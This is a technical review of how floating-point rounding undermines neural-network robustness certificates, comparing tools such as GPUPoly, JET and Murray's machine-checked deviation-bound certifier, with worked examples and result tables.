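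A second theorem applies this to classifiers. If a classifier of any kind gives the same answer throughout a box of a given size around each input in a set, then some floating-point network makes the same predictions on that set, and interval analysis can prove that network robust on boxes of the same size. Floating-point arithmetic therefore does not in principle limit how accurate a provably robust network can be.

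The theorems don't show how to find such a network by training, or whether it would be small enough to use. The proof builds detectors for regions of the input space and combines them to reproduce the target function, which is very different from training a network.

The guarantee also holds only for one way of running the network. Hwang and colleagues fix the floating-point format, round to nearest, and add from left to right. Their interval analysis rounds and adds in the same way, so its bounds cover the program's results but not the exact results, as in the "rounded to nearest" column of the three-bit example.

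The proof depends on rounding errors. In the three-bit system, adding 8 to x and then subtracting 8 gives 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and 2 for every x from 1.25 to 2.5. The two operations produce a step, which no linear function can do in real arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues use similar effects to build their detectors, and the theorem holds even for networks with no activation function. In real arithmetic, such a network computes only a linear function plus a constant, so a proof about its real-arithmetic version could tell us nothing about the program. Changing the number format or the order of addition could also remove the steps that the network's predictions depend on.

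## Why is sound rounding harder on GPUs?

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do far faster than ordinary processors. GPUs can round individual operations up or down, but the machine-learning libraries that most verifiers use on them don't offer this choice. To use directed rounding on a GPU, a verifier needs its own matrix multiplication code, as in GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly.

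### Backward substitution as matrix multiplication

DeepPoly bounds a neuron by substituting linear expressions backwards, one layer at a time. If each row of a matrix M holds the coefficients for one neuron, and F holds the weights of the layer being crossed, then one step for all the neurons is the product M·F. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre et al., 2020) gives a total of about n²N³ operations for n layers of N neurons, because DeepPoly repeats the substitution from every layer. The rows of M are independent, so a GPU can process many at once.

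Many GPU verifiers leave these products to a general library such as PyTorch. auto_LiRPA, the software behind α,β-CROWN, offers DeepPoly's substitution, plain intervals, and versions that tighten the bounds step by step with an optimiser, using gradients that PyTorch also supplies. Tsao and Talbot note that PyTorch gives a program no control over the rounding mode. PyRAT rounds outward on CPUs, but its GPU version can't guarantee this because it relies on PyTorch.

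Rounding errors in the optimiser can loosen a bound but cannot make it false, because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a ReLU. Only the passes that compute the bounds the verifier keeps need sound rounding, but they use the same matrix products as the optimiser.

### Three ways to compute a safe bound

On an ordinary processor, the rounding mode is a setting that the program switches before a group of operations. Frequent switching is slow, and Tsao and Talbot blame it for the poor speed of PyRAT's sound mode. On Nvidia GPUs, each instruction has its own rounding mode. CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs, has one addition that rounds down and another that rounds up, so the program doesn't have to switch modes. But the standard matrix libraries don't use these instructions.

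Another method rounds to nearest and then moves the result to the next representable number, down for a lower bound and up for an upper bound. The program must do this after every operation. One move covers the error of a single operation, which is at most half the gap between adjacent representable numbers, but it may not cover the accumulated error of a whole sum. In float32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, and the next number above 0 is 2^-149, but the exact answer is 1.

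The third method uses an ordinary matrix library and widens the result by a proven error bound. It suits GPUs, where a library may add the terms in any order, because the bound γₙ holds for every order.

Suppose a verifier multiplies the vector (2^24, 1, 2^24) by a matrix with rows (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1). The exact results are 1 and 2^25 + 1, but float32 arithmetic gives 0 and 2^25. The error bound is about 6 for both rows, so the verifier widens the results to intervals of about [−6, 6] and [2^25 − 6, 2^25 + 6]. Both intervals contain the exact result, but only the second is narrow relative to the result.

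For a whole box of inputs with midpoint c and half-widths r, the exact outputs of a matrix W lie within Wc ± |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A verifier that ignores rounding already computes these two products. The rounding error in Wc is at most γₙ|W||c|, which the verifier can fold into the second product:

Wz lies within fl(Wc) ± |W|(r + γₙ|c|) for every z in the box.

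The part after ± also rounds when the program computes it. Its terms are never negative, so its relative error is small, and multiplying it by a constant slightly above 1 covers the error. A step to the next representable number then covers the final addition or subtraction. (Underflow needs a further tiny constant.)

For 784 inputs and 128 neurons in float32, the constant can be 1.00005. The plain calculation takes about 401,000 additions and multiplications. The safe version adds 1,568 operations to widen r, 128 multiplications by the constant and 256 final steps, or about 0.5% more work. The saving is smaller in backward substitution, where the safe method needs two matrix products per step instead of one, the second to carry the error in the coefficients.

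A bound on the deployed program's output needs a further allowance for the program's own rounding.

### How GPUPoly works

GPUPoly uses CUDA's directed-rounding instructions and stores each coefficient in M as an interval. Müller and colleagues report that this doubles memory use and more than doubles the number of operations.

GPUPoly recovers the time in two ways. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends on a small block of neurons in the previous layer, so GPUPoly multiplies only the coefficients that can be nonzero. It also uses a quick interval pass to find neurons whose inputs can't change sign within the box. The ReLU is already linear for those neurons, so tighter bounds would not help, and GPUPoly stops computing them by dropping those neurons' rows from the matrix.

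The table gives the median time per image over 500 test images. DeepPoly ran on a 14-core processor and GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100. Both tools certified the same number of images.

| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | Ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | Ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | For provable robustness | 12 s | 0.54 ms |
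| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | For provable robustness | 309 s | 4.54 ms |

The last row shows a 68,000-fold speed-up. For the networks with ordinary training, the paper's text gives a speed-up of up to 250 times, but the times in its table imply about 900 times or more.

Much of the gain on the robustly trained networks comes from stopping early, so it depends on how the networks were trained. An 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with 558,000 neurons took a median of 16.9 ms per image after training for provable robustness. The same architecture took 397 s after adversarial training, which uses attacked images but does not optimize for easy verification.

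GPUPoly accounts for rounding error in both its own arithmetic and the network's. It handles its own with directed rounding instructions. To cover the network's multiplications, it moves every product outward to the next representable number before adding it to the sum. It includes no extra margin for the network's additions, because its own outward-rounded additions already cover a program that adds in the same format and order.

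The certificate therefore covers only a program that runs in the same floating-point format as the analysis. ERAN, the toolkit that contains GPUPoly, always runs it in float64. Murray had to change ERAN's code to get a float32 analysis, so someone who uses the standard version on a float32 network gets a certificate for a float64 program instead.

Müller and colleagues also claim that the bounds hold for any order of addition, and Murray assumes this. The earlier neuron that adds nine ones and 2^24 is a counterexample. A float32 analysis that adds the ones first gets a lower bound of 2^24 + 6, but the program can return 2^24 if it adds in a different order.

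### What the float32 allowance costs

Murray ran GPUPoly on the full test sets of five fully connected image classifiers, one each for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two for EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. Murray measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to a limit that ranged from 0.0025 to 0.011 depending on the data set.

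| Network | Hidden layers | Float64 | Float32, generous | Float32, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 of 128 neurons | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 12, mostly of 128 | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8, from 512 down to 128 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | Same as CIFAR-10 | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 8 of 512 | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

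In float64 the allowance costs nothing. GPUPoly gave the same verdict on every image as a version with no allowance for the network's rounding.

The last column combines the loss from allowing for the network's float32 rounding with the loss from rounding the analysis's own arithmetic in float32. To separate the two, Murray built the generous version, which keeps GPUPoly's own arithmetic in float64 and widens each product by 2^-24 of its size, the error of a float32 multiplication. It ignores the float32 error from additions and from storing the input, so it is not sound for the float32 program. It should certify more than a sound version of the same method, but it still loses over 90% of the verified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

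The allowances grow so much because they never cancel, while the coefficients do. Suppose a network applies the first-layer matrix of the small classifier, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), eight times with every ReLU active. Applying it twice only doubles the input, because the other products cancel, so after eight layers the exact coefficients are 16 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. But each matrix product adds an allowance of u times the sum of the absolute values of its terms, and every later layer multiplies that allowance by the absolute values of its weights. Each of the four final coefficients has an allowance of about 352u, of which 128u comes from the first product.

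This gets much worse with width. For an N × N matrix whose entries of 1 and −1 cancel in the same way, the allowance from the first product alone ends up N³u times the largest exact coefficient. In float32, this ratio is 1/8 for N = 128 and 8 for N = 512. In float64, it is below 2 × 10^-8 in both cases.

These figures are only a rough guide, because real weights don't cancel so neatly and neurons that are switched off drop out of the products. But they fit the results for the two networks in the table with uniform layers. The one with eight layers of 128 neurons kept nearly all of its verified accuracy in the generous version, while the one with eight layers of 512 lost nearly all of it. Wider bounds also make it appear that more ReLUs could be either on or off, which forces DeepPoly to use looser approximations in later layers.

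The loss of verified accuracy depends on more than size. The CIFAR-10 network and the 62-class EMNIST network have the same hidden layers, but the generous version kept 7% of the verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70% on EMNIST. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values, and the CIFAR-10 network's margins were probably smaller relative to the rounding allowance.

All five networks were trained for a Lipschitz certifier, and Murray wanted to compare GPUPoly with such a certifier, which lost much less in float32. Murray did not test networks trained for bound propagation. These may lose less with GPUPoly because fewer of their neurons can switch within the box, and because GPUPoly often stops on them before the allowances have passed through many layers.

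### Searching with sound intervals

GPUPoly can't always decide a property. The usual way to make such a tool complete is to add a mixed-integer solver, but that brings back unprotected rounding. Tsao and Talbot's solver, JET, uses directed rounding throughout its search. It is based on constraint programming, which narrows the possible values of variables until they satisfy every constraint or no values remain.

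For each box of inputs, JET gives every neuron an interval and treats each operation in the network as a constraint. It also adds the opposite of the property being checked, for example that class B scores at least as high as class A. It then tightens the intervals forwards from the inputs and backwards from the outputs. If an interval becomes empty, the box contains no counterexample. Otherwise JET tests the box's midpoint, and if it is not a counterexample, JET cuts the box in half along its widest input and repeats. Boxes narrower than 10^-6 count as undecided.

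In the small classifier with ε = 0.3, plain intervals gave a lower bound of −0.45 on the margin. Over a strip of the box in which x₁ varies by d, the same calculation gives 0.15 − d. Cutting the 0.6-wide range of x₁ into eight strips therefore proves that the margin is at least 0.075 everywhere. With 784 pixels this approach becomes very slow, since halving the range of every input once produces 2^784 boxes.

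Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine of the 100 problems in SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the 2025 verification competition VNN-COMP designed to check whether verifiers answer correctly. Each problem is a network with one hidden layer, and each tool had five minutes. JET found counterexamples for two of the small problems and ran out of time on the other seven. It has therefore not yet proved a property in a published test, and its record of no wrong answers is weak evidence that its proofs are sound.

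PyRAT's GPU version reported proofs for the same two problems, although both have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN made the same error on both problems when it ran on the CPU and on one when it ran on the GPU. Tsao and Talbot had switched off the attacks these tools normally run before they attempt a proof. With its competition settings, α,β-CROWN answered every SAT-ReLU problem correctly. Rounding is a plausible cause of the errors, but Tsao and Talbot did not trace them to particular operations, so other software faults remain possible. PyRAT's sound CPU version ran out of time on both problems, so its results don't show whether rounding was the cause.

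JET's guarantee is also about the real-arithmetic network. When JET works backwards from x = y + z, it concludes that y lies in the interval for x − z. If x and z are both 2^24, it concludes that y is 0. But in float32, 2^24 + 1 also rounds to 2^24, so JET would wrongly rule out y = 1.

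## How far can rounding move a network's output, and can a certificate allow for it?

GPUPoly allows for the network's rounding inside its own analysis, where the allowances grow with every matrix product. A verifier can instead prove its result for the real-arithmetic network and separately bound the deviation, the difference between the floating-point and real-arithmetic outputs. If the deviation is provably smaller than the margin in that proof, rounding cannot change the answer. Numerical analysts have long derived such bounds from a program's formulas, without running every input, and several groups have applied their methods to neural networks. Murray turned such a bound into a certificate.

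### Forward and backward error

The forward error is the difference between the computed output and the exact one. The backward error is the smallest relative change to the weights and the input that would make exact arithmetic give the computed output. Suppose a program returns 0.7500001 for the margin of the two-input classifier at (1, 0.5), where the exact margin is 0.75. The forward error is 10^-7. Exact arithmetic would give 0.7500001 if the bias were 0.2499999 instead of 0.25, so the backward error is at most the relative change in the bias, 4 × 10^-7. The condition number measures how sensitive the output is to such changes. To first order, the relative forward error is at most the condition number times the backward error.

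Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, bound both the forward and backward errors for networks of any depth. Their backward bounds are useful for comparing architectures because they depend mainly on the number and size of the layers and very little on the weights' values. However, a small backward error does not settle whether the predicted class can change, and a large one can be harmless. For example, tanh is almost flat at 10, so by their first-order formula a relative error of one float32 unit roundoff in its output corresponds to a change of about 70% in its input. Beuzeville and colleagues had to approximate the true backward error when they tested their bounds on random and trained networks, because computing it exactly for a classifier would mean finding an optimal adversarial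 attack.

The forward analysis in El arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, follows each neuron separately. A neuron's relative error grows in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of its terms, divided by the absolute value of their sum. In the small classifier at (1, 0.5), this ratio is 1.5/1.5 = 1 for the first hidden neuron and 1.5/0.5 = 3 for the second, where the terms partly cancel. To first order, a neuron's error bound is

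ratio × (rounding in this layer + largest relative error from the previous layer),

multiplied by 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off.

El arar and colleagues used this to decide which neurons need more precision. Their program computes a layer in an 8-bit floating-point format, then recomputes the sensitive neurons in float16. They tested networks of 3, 5 and 8 layers (about 0.7 to 3.8 million weights) on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. On average, between 77% and 90% of the ReLUs were off, and recomputing at most a quarter of the neurons was enough to match the accuracy of float16. The experiments compare accuracy with the amount of computation and don't measure how close the bound comes to the true error. The program also replaces the numerator of the ratio with a constant to save time, so its choices are good guesses but aren't guaranteed.

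Another drawback of a relative bound for verification is that the ratio grows without limit as the exact sum approaches zero, and the most important cases for a verifier to decide are those with margins close to zero. Murray also points out that both analyses cover only execution at one given input and assume no overflow, whereas a certificate has to cover every input in a region.

### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

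Mary and Higham (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, treat rounding errors as random, which turns the rule of thumb that errors grow with the square root of n into a bound that holds with a stated probability. Beuzeville and colleagues use a later version of it, which assumes that each error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were. The factor on each term of a sum then drops from γₙ to about

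λ√n·u, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2),

where the analyst chooses λ. With λ = 6, the chance of exceeding the bound is about 3 × 10^-8 per term. For a first-layer neuron on MNIST in float32, the factor falls from 4.7 × 10^-5 to 1.0 × 10^-5. For CIFAR-10 in float16 it falls from 3.5 to 0.18.

Ordinary rounding to nearest does not satisfy this assumption, but stochastic rounding does. Stochastic rounding goes up or down at random, with a higher probability of choosing the nearer number. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that the resulting errors have mean zero.

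Even then, the bound would not give the kind of certificate discussed here. It holds with high probability for one execution on one input, but a ball around an image contains so many inputs that their small failure probabilities add up to 1 or more. Probabilistic bounds are better suited to choosing a number format for ordinary use.

### Tools that track the error

*A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (Lauter and Volkova, 2020) describes a tool that derives rounding error bounds from a trained Keras model. It runs the network with every number replaced by a record that holds the ordinary value, ranges for the exact and rounded values, and bounds on the absolute and relative error. The bounds are multiples of 2^(1−k), twice the unit roundoff of a format with k significant bits, so one run gives bounds for many formats.

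The tool tracks both absolute and relative error because some operations are easier to bound with one and some with the other. When numbers are added, their absolute errors add up, but the relative error has no limit if the terms cancel. Relative errors work well for multiplication and division. The exponential turns an absolute error in its input into a relative error in its output. When one kind of error has no finite bound, the tool sets it to infinity and continues with the other. Each number also carries an identifier so that the tool recognises x − x as 0, whereas plain interval arithmetic would give a range from −2 to 2 for x between −1 and 1.

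| Network | Parameters | Largest absolute error, in units of 2^(1−k) | Largest relative error, in the same units | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, three dense layers | 0.7 million | 1.1 | 3.4 | 12 s per class |
| MobileNet, for ImageNet photographs | 27 million | 22.4 | 11.5 | 4.2 h per class |
| Pendulum controller, two dense layers | Very small | 1.7 | No finite bound | 0.1 s |

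These bounds are tight enough to explain why classifiers tolerate low precision. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Lauter and Volkova prove that an absolute error in the scores causes a relative error in the probabilities that is at most 5.5 times as large, however many classes there are. If the top class has a probability of at least 60%, a relative error below 9.1% in each probability cannot change the predicted class. With 8 significant bits, the bound for MobileNet is 11.5/128, or 9.0%, just under this limit.

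However, the 60% is an assumption about the input, which the tool does not prove. Lauter and Volkova also run the analysis on one representative image per class and say no further tests are necessary. The result applies to another image only if the ranges in the analysis include that image's values, because rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded.

The bound for the pendulum controller holds over a region, because the inputs range over the whole interval from −6 to 6. Lauter and Volkova remark that an existing proof about that network could simply incorporate the absolute error. *Algorithms and data structures for automatic precision estimation of neural networks* (Netay, 2025) describes a different kind of tool, an extension of PyTorch that estimates how many significant bits of each number are correct. This helps in monitoring individual runs, but it does not bound the error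 on inputs that have not been run.

### The deviation recurrence

Murray bounds the absolute deviation for every input in a Euclidean ball, one layer at a time. Suppose that a layer should receive the vector z but receives z + d, because earlier layers have rounded. It multiplies this vector by the weight matrix W, adds the bias b and applies ReLU. By the standard error model, the computed product equals

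(W + ΔW)(z + d), with each entry of ΔW at most γₙ times the size of the matching entry of W,

apart from a tiny underflow term. This is a backward-error statement, because it describes the rounded result as the exact result for slightly different weights. Subtracting the exact product Wz leaves

Wd + ΔW(z + d).

The first term is the old deviation after it has passed through the layer, and the second is the layer's own rounding.

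To bound the lengths of these vectors, write ‖W‖ for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Let |W| be the same matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The rounding term needs ‖|W|‖ because the signs of the rounding errors are unknown, so the bound cannot count on positive and negative weights cancelling. The bias addition rounds once more, which raises γₙ to γₙ₊₁ and adds an error of up to u‖b‖. ReLU rounds nothing and never moves two values further apart. Leaving out underflow, the deviation after layer ℓ is therefore at most

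D_ℓ = α_ℓ·D_(ℓ−1) + β_ℓ, where

α_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ + γₙ₊₁‖|W_ℓ|‖ and β_ℓ = γₙ₊₁‖|W_ℓ|‖·r_(ℓ−1) + u‖b_ℓ‖.

Here r_(ℓ−1) is an upper bound on the length of the exact vector that enters layer ℓ. It starts at r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε, which covers every input in the ball, and follows the recurrence r_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖·r_(ℓ−1) + ‖b_ℓ‖. The deviation starts at D₀ = 0 because the input is already in the network's number format.

The last layer needs a slightly different formula because only the margin between the two classes' scores matters there. The deviation from earlier layers can change the margin by at most its length times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows. The program rounds the two scores separately, so their rounding errors may not cancel, and the bound adds them.

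This calculation can be done by hand for the two-input classifier. Its first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so ‖W‖ = √2 and ‖|W|‖ = 2. With n = 2, the factor γ₃ is about 3u. The output layer passes the two hidden values through and adds a bias of 0.25 to class B. The table gives the results at x = (1, 0.5) and over the ball of radius 0.3 around it, ignoring terms of size u².

| Step | At x | Over the ball |
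|---|---|---|
| Length of the input, r₀ | 1.118 | 1.418 |
| Deviation after the first layer, D₁ = 2 × 3u × r₀ | 6.7u | 8.5u |
| Length of the exact hidden vector, r₁ = √2 × r₀ | 1.581 | 2.005 |
| Effect of D₁ on the margin, √2 × D₁ | 9.5u | 12.0u |
| Rounding in the output layer, 3√2u × r₁ + 0.25u | 7.0u | 8.8u |
| Bound on the error in the margin | 16.4u | 20.8u |

In float32, the last row is 9.8 × 10^-7 and 1.2 × 10^-6. The true deviation at x is 0 because every sum there happens to be exact. The bound is larger because it uses only the layer sizes and a few norms, so it must also hold for other weights whose sums would round.

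### Checking for overflow along the way

The error model fails if any result overflows, so the certifier must first rule out overflow for every input in the ball. To do this for one layer, it needs a limit on the vector that the program feeds into the layer. The exact vector has length at most r_(ℓ−1), and the computed one can be longer by up to D_(ℓ−1). No dot product can then have terms whose absolute values add up to more than

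S = (length of the longest weight row) × (r_(ℓ−1) + D_(ℓ−1)).

The layer cannot overflow if S(1 + γₙ), plus the largest bias and a tiny underflow term, stays below the format's largest finite number. In float16, a weight row and an input that each have Euclidean norm 256 fail this check.

The overflow check needs a deviation bound, and the deviation bound is valid only if nothing overflows. The certifier avoids circularity by alternating between the two, layer by layer. The first layer's check uses D₀ = 0, which needs no proof. If that check passes, D₁ is valid and can be used in the second layer's check, and so on to the output. If any check fails, the certifier does not certify the input.

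Murray also extends the bounds to software that replaces subnormal numbers with zero. In float32, the absolute error per operation rises from 2^-150 to 2^-126, additions can also introduce this error, and the starting deviation is no longer exactly 0. These larger constants are still negligible, and a certificate computed with them is valid whether or not the software makes this replacement.

### From the bounds to a certificate

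A floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant, so the simpler approach of using one in the usual check doesn't work. For example, a float32 program that computes x + 1 returns 1 when x = 2^-24, because the exact sum is a tie and rounds down. For the next larger input, 2^-24 + 2^-47, the sum rounds up to 1 + 2^-23. An input change of 2^-47 has moved the output by 2^-23, which is 2^24 (about 17 million) times as much. In real arithmetic, the two changes would be equal. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are, so only the spacing of the numbers limits the ratio. A format contains finitely many numbers, so a largest ratio exists, but a certifier that used it would reject practically everything.

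Murray therefore applies the Lipschitz constant L only to the real-arithmetic network and crosses between the two kinds of arithmetic twice. Let E_x be the bound on the margin's error at x and E_ball the bound over the whole ball. For any x′ in the ball:

1. The floating-point margin at x′ is at least the real-arithmetic margin at x′ minus E_ball.
2. The real-arithmetic margin at x′ is at least the real-arithmetic margin at x minus L·ε.
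3. The real-arithmetic margin at x is at least the floating-point margin at x minus E_x.

The certifier knows the floating-point margin at x, because it can run the program there. It certifies x if

floating-point margin at x − L·ε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

For the small classifier with L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the left side is 0.75 − 0.6 − 0.0000022, which is positive. The two error terms reduce the largest radius the certifier can prove, 0.375, by about 0.000001. A program that passes the check gives the same class to every float32 input in the ball.

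### Why a fixed allowance is not a proof

Subtracting 0.0001 from every margin cannot replace calculating the rounding error. That allowance would have been 45 times larger than necessary for this classifier, but it is too small for the version that adds and subtracts 2^24. That version still has L = 2 in real arithmetic, so at ε = 0.36 the real-arithmetic check leaves 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03, far more than the allowance. Yet the float32 program gives a different class to (0.75, 0.25), which is only 0.354 away from x.

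The recurrence accounts for this through the term u‖b‖. The extra layer has a bias of 2^24 on both neurons, so the term is 2^-24 × 2^24 × √2, or about 1.4, and it adds about 2 to the error in the margin. The term enters both E_x and E_ball, so the certifier subtracts at least 4 from a floating-point margin of 1.75 and rejects the input.

Choosing a larger fixed allowance does not help. Multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by a large power of two leaves the program's answers unchanged (unless something overflows), but the margins, L and the rounding errors all grow by that factor. Any fixed allowance then becomes negligible, while the computed allowance grows with the errors.

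Murray's certifier does nearly all of its calculation in exact fractions so that the allowance doesn't have to cover the certifier's own rounding. It computes only the spectral norms in float64, and it tracks the rounding error in them.

### How many certificates the allowance costs

Murray tested the certifier on six fully connected ReLU networks in float32. Five are the image classifiers from the GPUPoly comparison. The sixth has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and uses 28 measurements to sort events from HIGGS, a particle-physics data set, into two classes. The table gives verified accuracy over each complete test set.

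| Network | Radius | Real-arithmetic check | Worst-case allowance | Deviation at x measured | Activation lengths measured too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.28% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 78.94% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 25.57% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 59.98% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.97% | 75.01% |
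| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 69.74% | 70.06% |

The last two columns use a float64 run of the same network to shrink the allowance. At x itself, the float32 network's deviation is at most the measured difference between the two runs plus the worst-case bound on the float64 run's deviation. The float64 bound is hundreds of millions of times smaller than the float32 bound, so this removes nearly all of the worst-case slack at x.

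The certifier cannot measure the rest of the ball in this way, because it cannot run every input. It can, however, replace the worst-case lengths r_ℓ, which assume that every layer stretches its input as much as possible. It instead uses the length measured in the float64 run at x, plus the most that a move of ε could add, plus the float64 run's own error bound. Both measurements still give proofs. On CIFAR-10 they recover 10.6 of the 19 percentage points lost, but increase the time per input from 6 to 14 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

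In float64 the certifier accepts exactly the inputs that pass the real-arithmetic check, even with the rounding allowance. In float16 it certifies no inputs on any of the networks tested. The tiny classifier would still pass in float16, because its total allowance is 37u, or 0.018, and its remaining margin is 0.15. In a real network the errors compound across layers. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 neurons, γₙ₊₁ in float16 is 0.065, and ‖|W|‖ can be up to 11 times ‖W‖. α_ℓ can then be 1.7 times ‖W‖, so over seven such layers the bound on an early error can grow about 47 times more than the error would in the exact network. In float32, α_ℓ is at most 1.0001 times ‖W‖.

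On the networks that Murray rigged with a bias of a million or more, the certifier certifies nothing at the usual radii. Many of the rejected certificates may have been true, since the search refuted only 24 of the 9,549 that the real-arithmetic certifier had issued for the rigged MNIST network. But the rounding errors in these networks are large, and the bound does not distinguish the inputs they affect from the rest.

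### What drives the cost

CIFAR-10 is the outlier. The share of test images certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly, falls by 27.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.2 on the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. The size of the hidden layers therefore does not explain the difference, which Murray attributes to the ratio r₀/ε. The rounding allowance grows with the length of the input, while the amount L·ε that the real-arithmetic check already subtracts grows with the radius, so the allowance is larger relative to L·ε when the input is long and the radius is small.

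| Network | r₀/ε | Average rounding allowance divided by average L·ε |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 35 | 0.08 |
| HIGGS, layers of 512 | 52 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 207 | 1.09 |

On CIFAR-10 the allowance is as large as L·ε. The ratio r₀/ε is probably only part of the reason, because it is about 6 times larger for CIFAR-10 than for EMNIST, while the relative allowance is about 14 times larger. CIFAR-10 images also have 3,072 values instead of 784, which makes γₙ in the first layer about 4 times larger.

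The loss of certified inputs to the worst-case allowance also grows with network width. When Murray trained HIGGS networks with hidden layers of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 neurons, it rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Measuring the rounding error against float64 reduced the loss to at most 1.4 points. These networks are small by current standards, so the loss may be greater in larger ones.

Even without an allowance for rounding, the real-arithmetic check certified only 46% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Attacks showed that at least 33% were not robust, which leaves about a fifth undecided. A tighter Lipschitz constant would leave more margin for the rounding allowance. The theorem accepts any constant that is valid on the ball, including one computed for that ball alone.

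Even on CIFAR-10, Murray's certifier kept 77% of its real-arithmetic verified accuracy in float32, far more than GPUPoly did. He attributes this to the form of his rounding-error allowance, a single quantity that grows from layer to layer with the spectral norms. Training for Lipschitz certification keeps those norms small.

### What a machine has checked

Murray proved every numbered result in his main text with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. He built on LAProof, a Rocq library of error bounds for linear algebra. He assumed without proof that the spectral norm exists and has nine standard properties, and he also relied on some of Rocq's usual axioms.

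The results come from a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the output of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier on three image networks, and he audited the floating-point part by hand. He used AI tools to write the Python code and develop the Rocq proofs. This matters little for the proofs because Rocq checks them, so a reader needs to trust only the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. Rocq does not check the Python code, so a bug there could still produce a false certificate.

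The theory covers only activations that the program computes without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. Murray expects it to cover ordinary convolutions, which are linear, but he tested only fully connected networks. The machine-checked proof is narrower than the written argument. It omits the extension to software that flushes subnormals and assumes that the program adds the terms of each dot product from left to right. For any other order, the certificate relies on the textbook result that γₙ does not depend on the order.

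## Does exact arithmetic in the verifier solve the problem?

Murray's certifier computes with fractions so that its own rounding cannot produce a false certificate. Every floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, and sums, products and quotients of fractions are also fractions, so nothing needs rounding. But the proof still covers only the network's formula, not its floating-point execution, so an exact verifier would issue the same false certificate for the classifier that adds and subtracts 2^24.

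Exact arithmetic protects against claims that are false for the formula, such as the claim that Zombori and colleagues' backdoored network is robust. But it is slow, because the product of two fractions has about as many digits as the two fractions combined. A faster approach is to find an answer with a floating-point solver and then check it rigorously.

### A rigorous bound from an approximate answer

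Take the part of the box with ε = 0.3 where the classifier's second hidden neuron is off, so x₁ ≤ x₂. The margin there is x₁ + x₂ − 0.25, and finding its smallest value is a linear program with two variables:

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0, 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.3 and 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.8.

The minimum is 1.4, at (0.7, 0.7). To prove this, choose a multiplier y ≥ 0 and subtract y(x₂ − x₁), which is never negative at a permitted point. This gives

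x₁ + x₂ ≥ (1 + y)x₁ + (1 − y)x₂.

The smallest value of the right-hand side follows directly from the two ranges. With y = 1 it is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4.

Solvers compute approximate values of such multipliers, known as dual values, along with the solution. Suppose the solver returns y = 1.000001. The right-hand side is then 2.000001x₁ − 0.000001x₂. A solver with a tolerance of 10^-6 may treat the second coefficient as zero and report a minimum of 2.000001 × 0.7 = 1.4000007, which is too high. The safe calculation keeps the coefficient and uses the worst value of x₂, 0.8. This gives a bound of 1.4000007 − 0.0000008 = 1.3999999, which is valid and only 10^-7 below the true minimum.

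Any multipliers y ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so errors in the solver's multipliers can only loosen it. The final evaluation of the bound must be rigorous, but it can use either fractions or directed rounding. With directed rounding, the verifier computes an interval for each coefficient, finds the smallest product of a value in that interval and a value in the variable's range, and rounds the sum of these products down. For a large problem, this takes one pass over the constraints instead of solving the whole problem exactly.

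Neumaier and Shcherbina published this method for linear and mixed-integer programs in 2004. It needs a finite range for every variable, which a verifier can get by propagating sound bounds from the input box. For a mixed-integer program, it also needs a safe bound for every case in the search and a proof that any constraints the solver added are valid. Commercial solvers don't expose many of these steps, so a user can't easily add these safeguards from outside.

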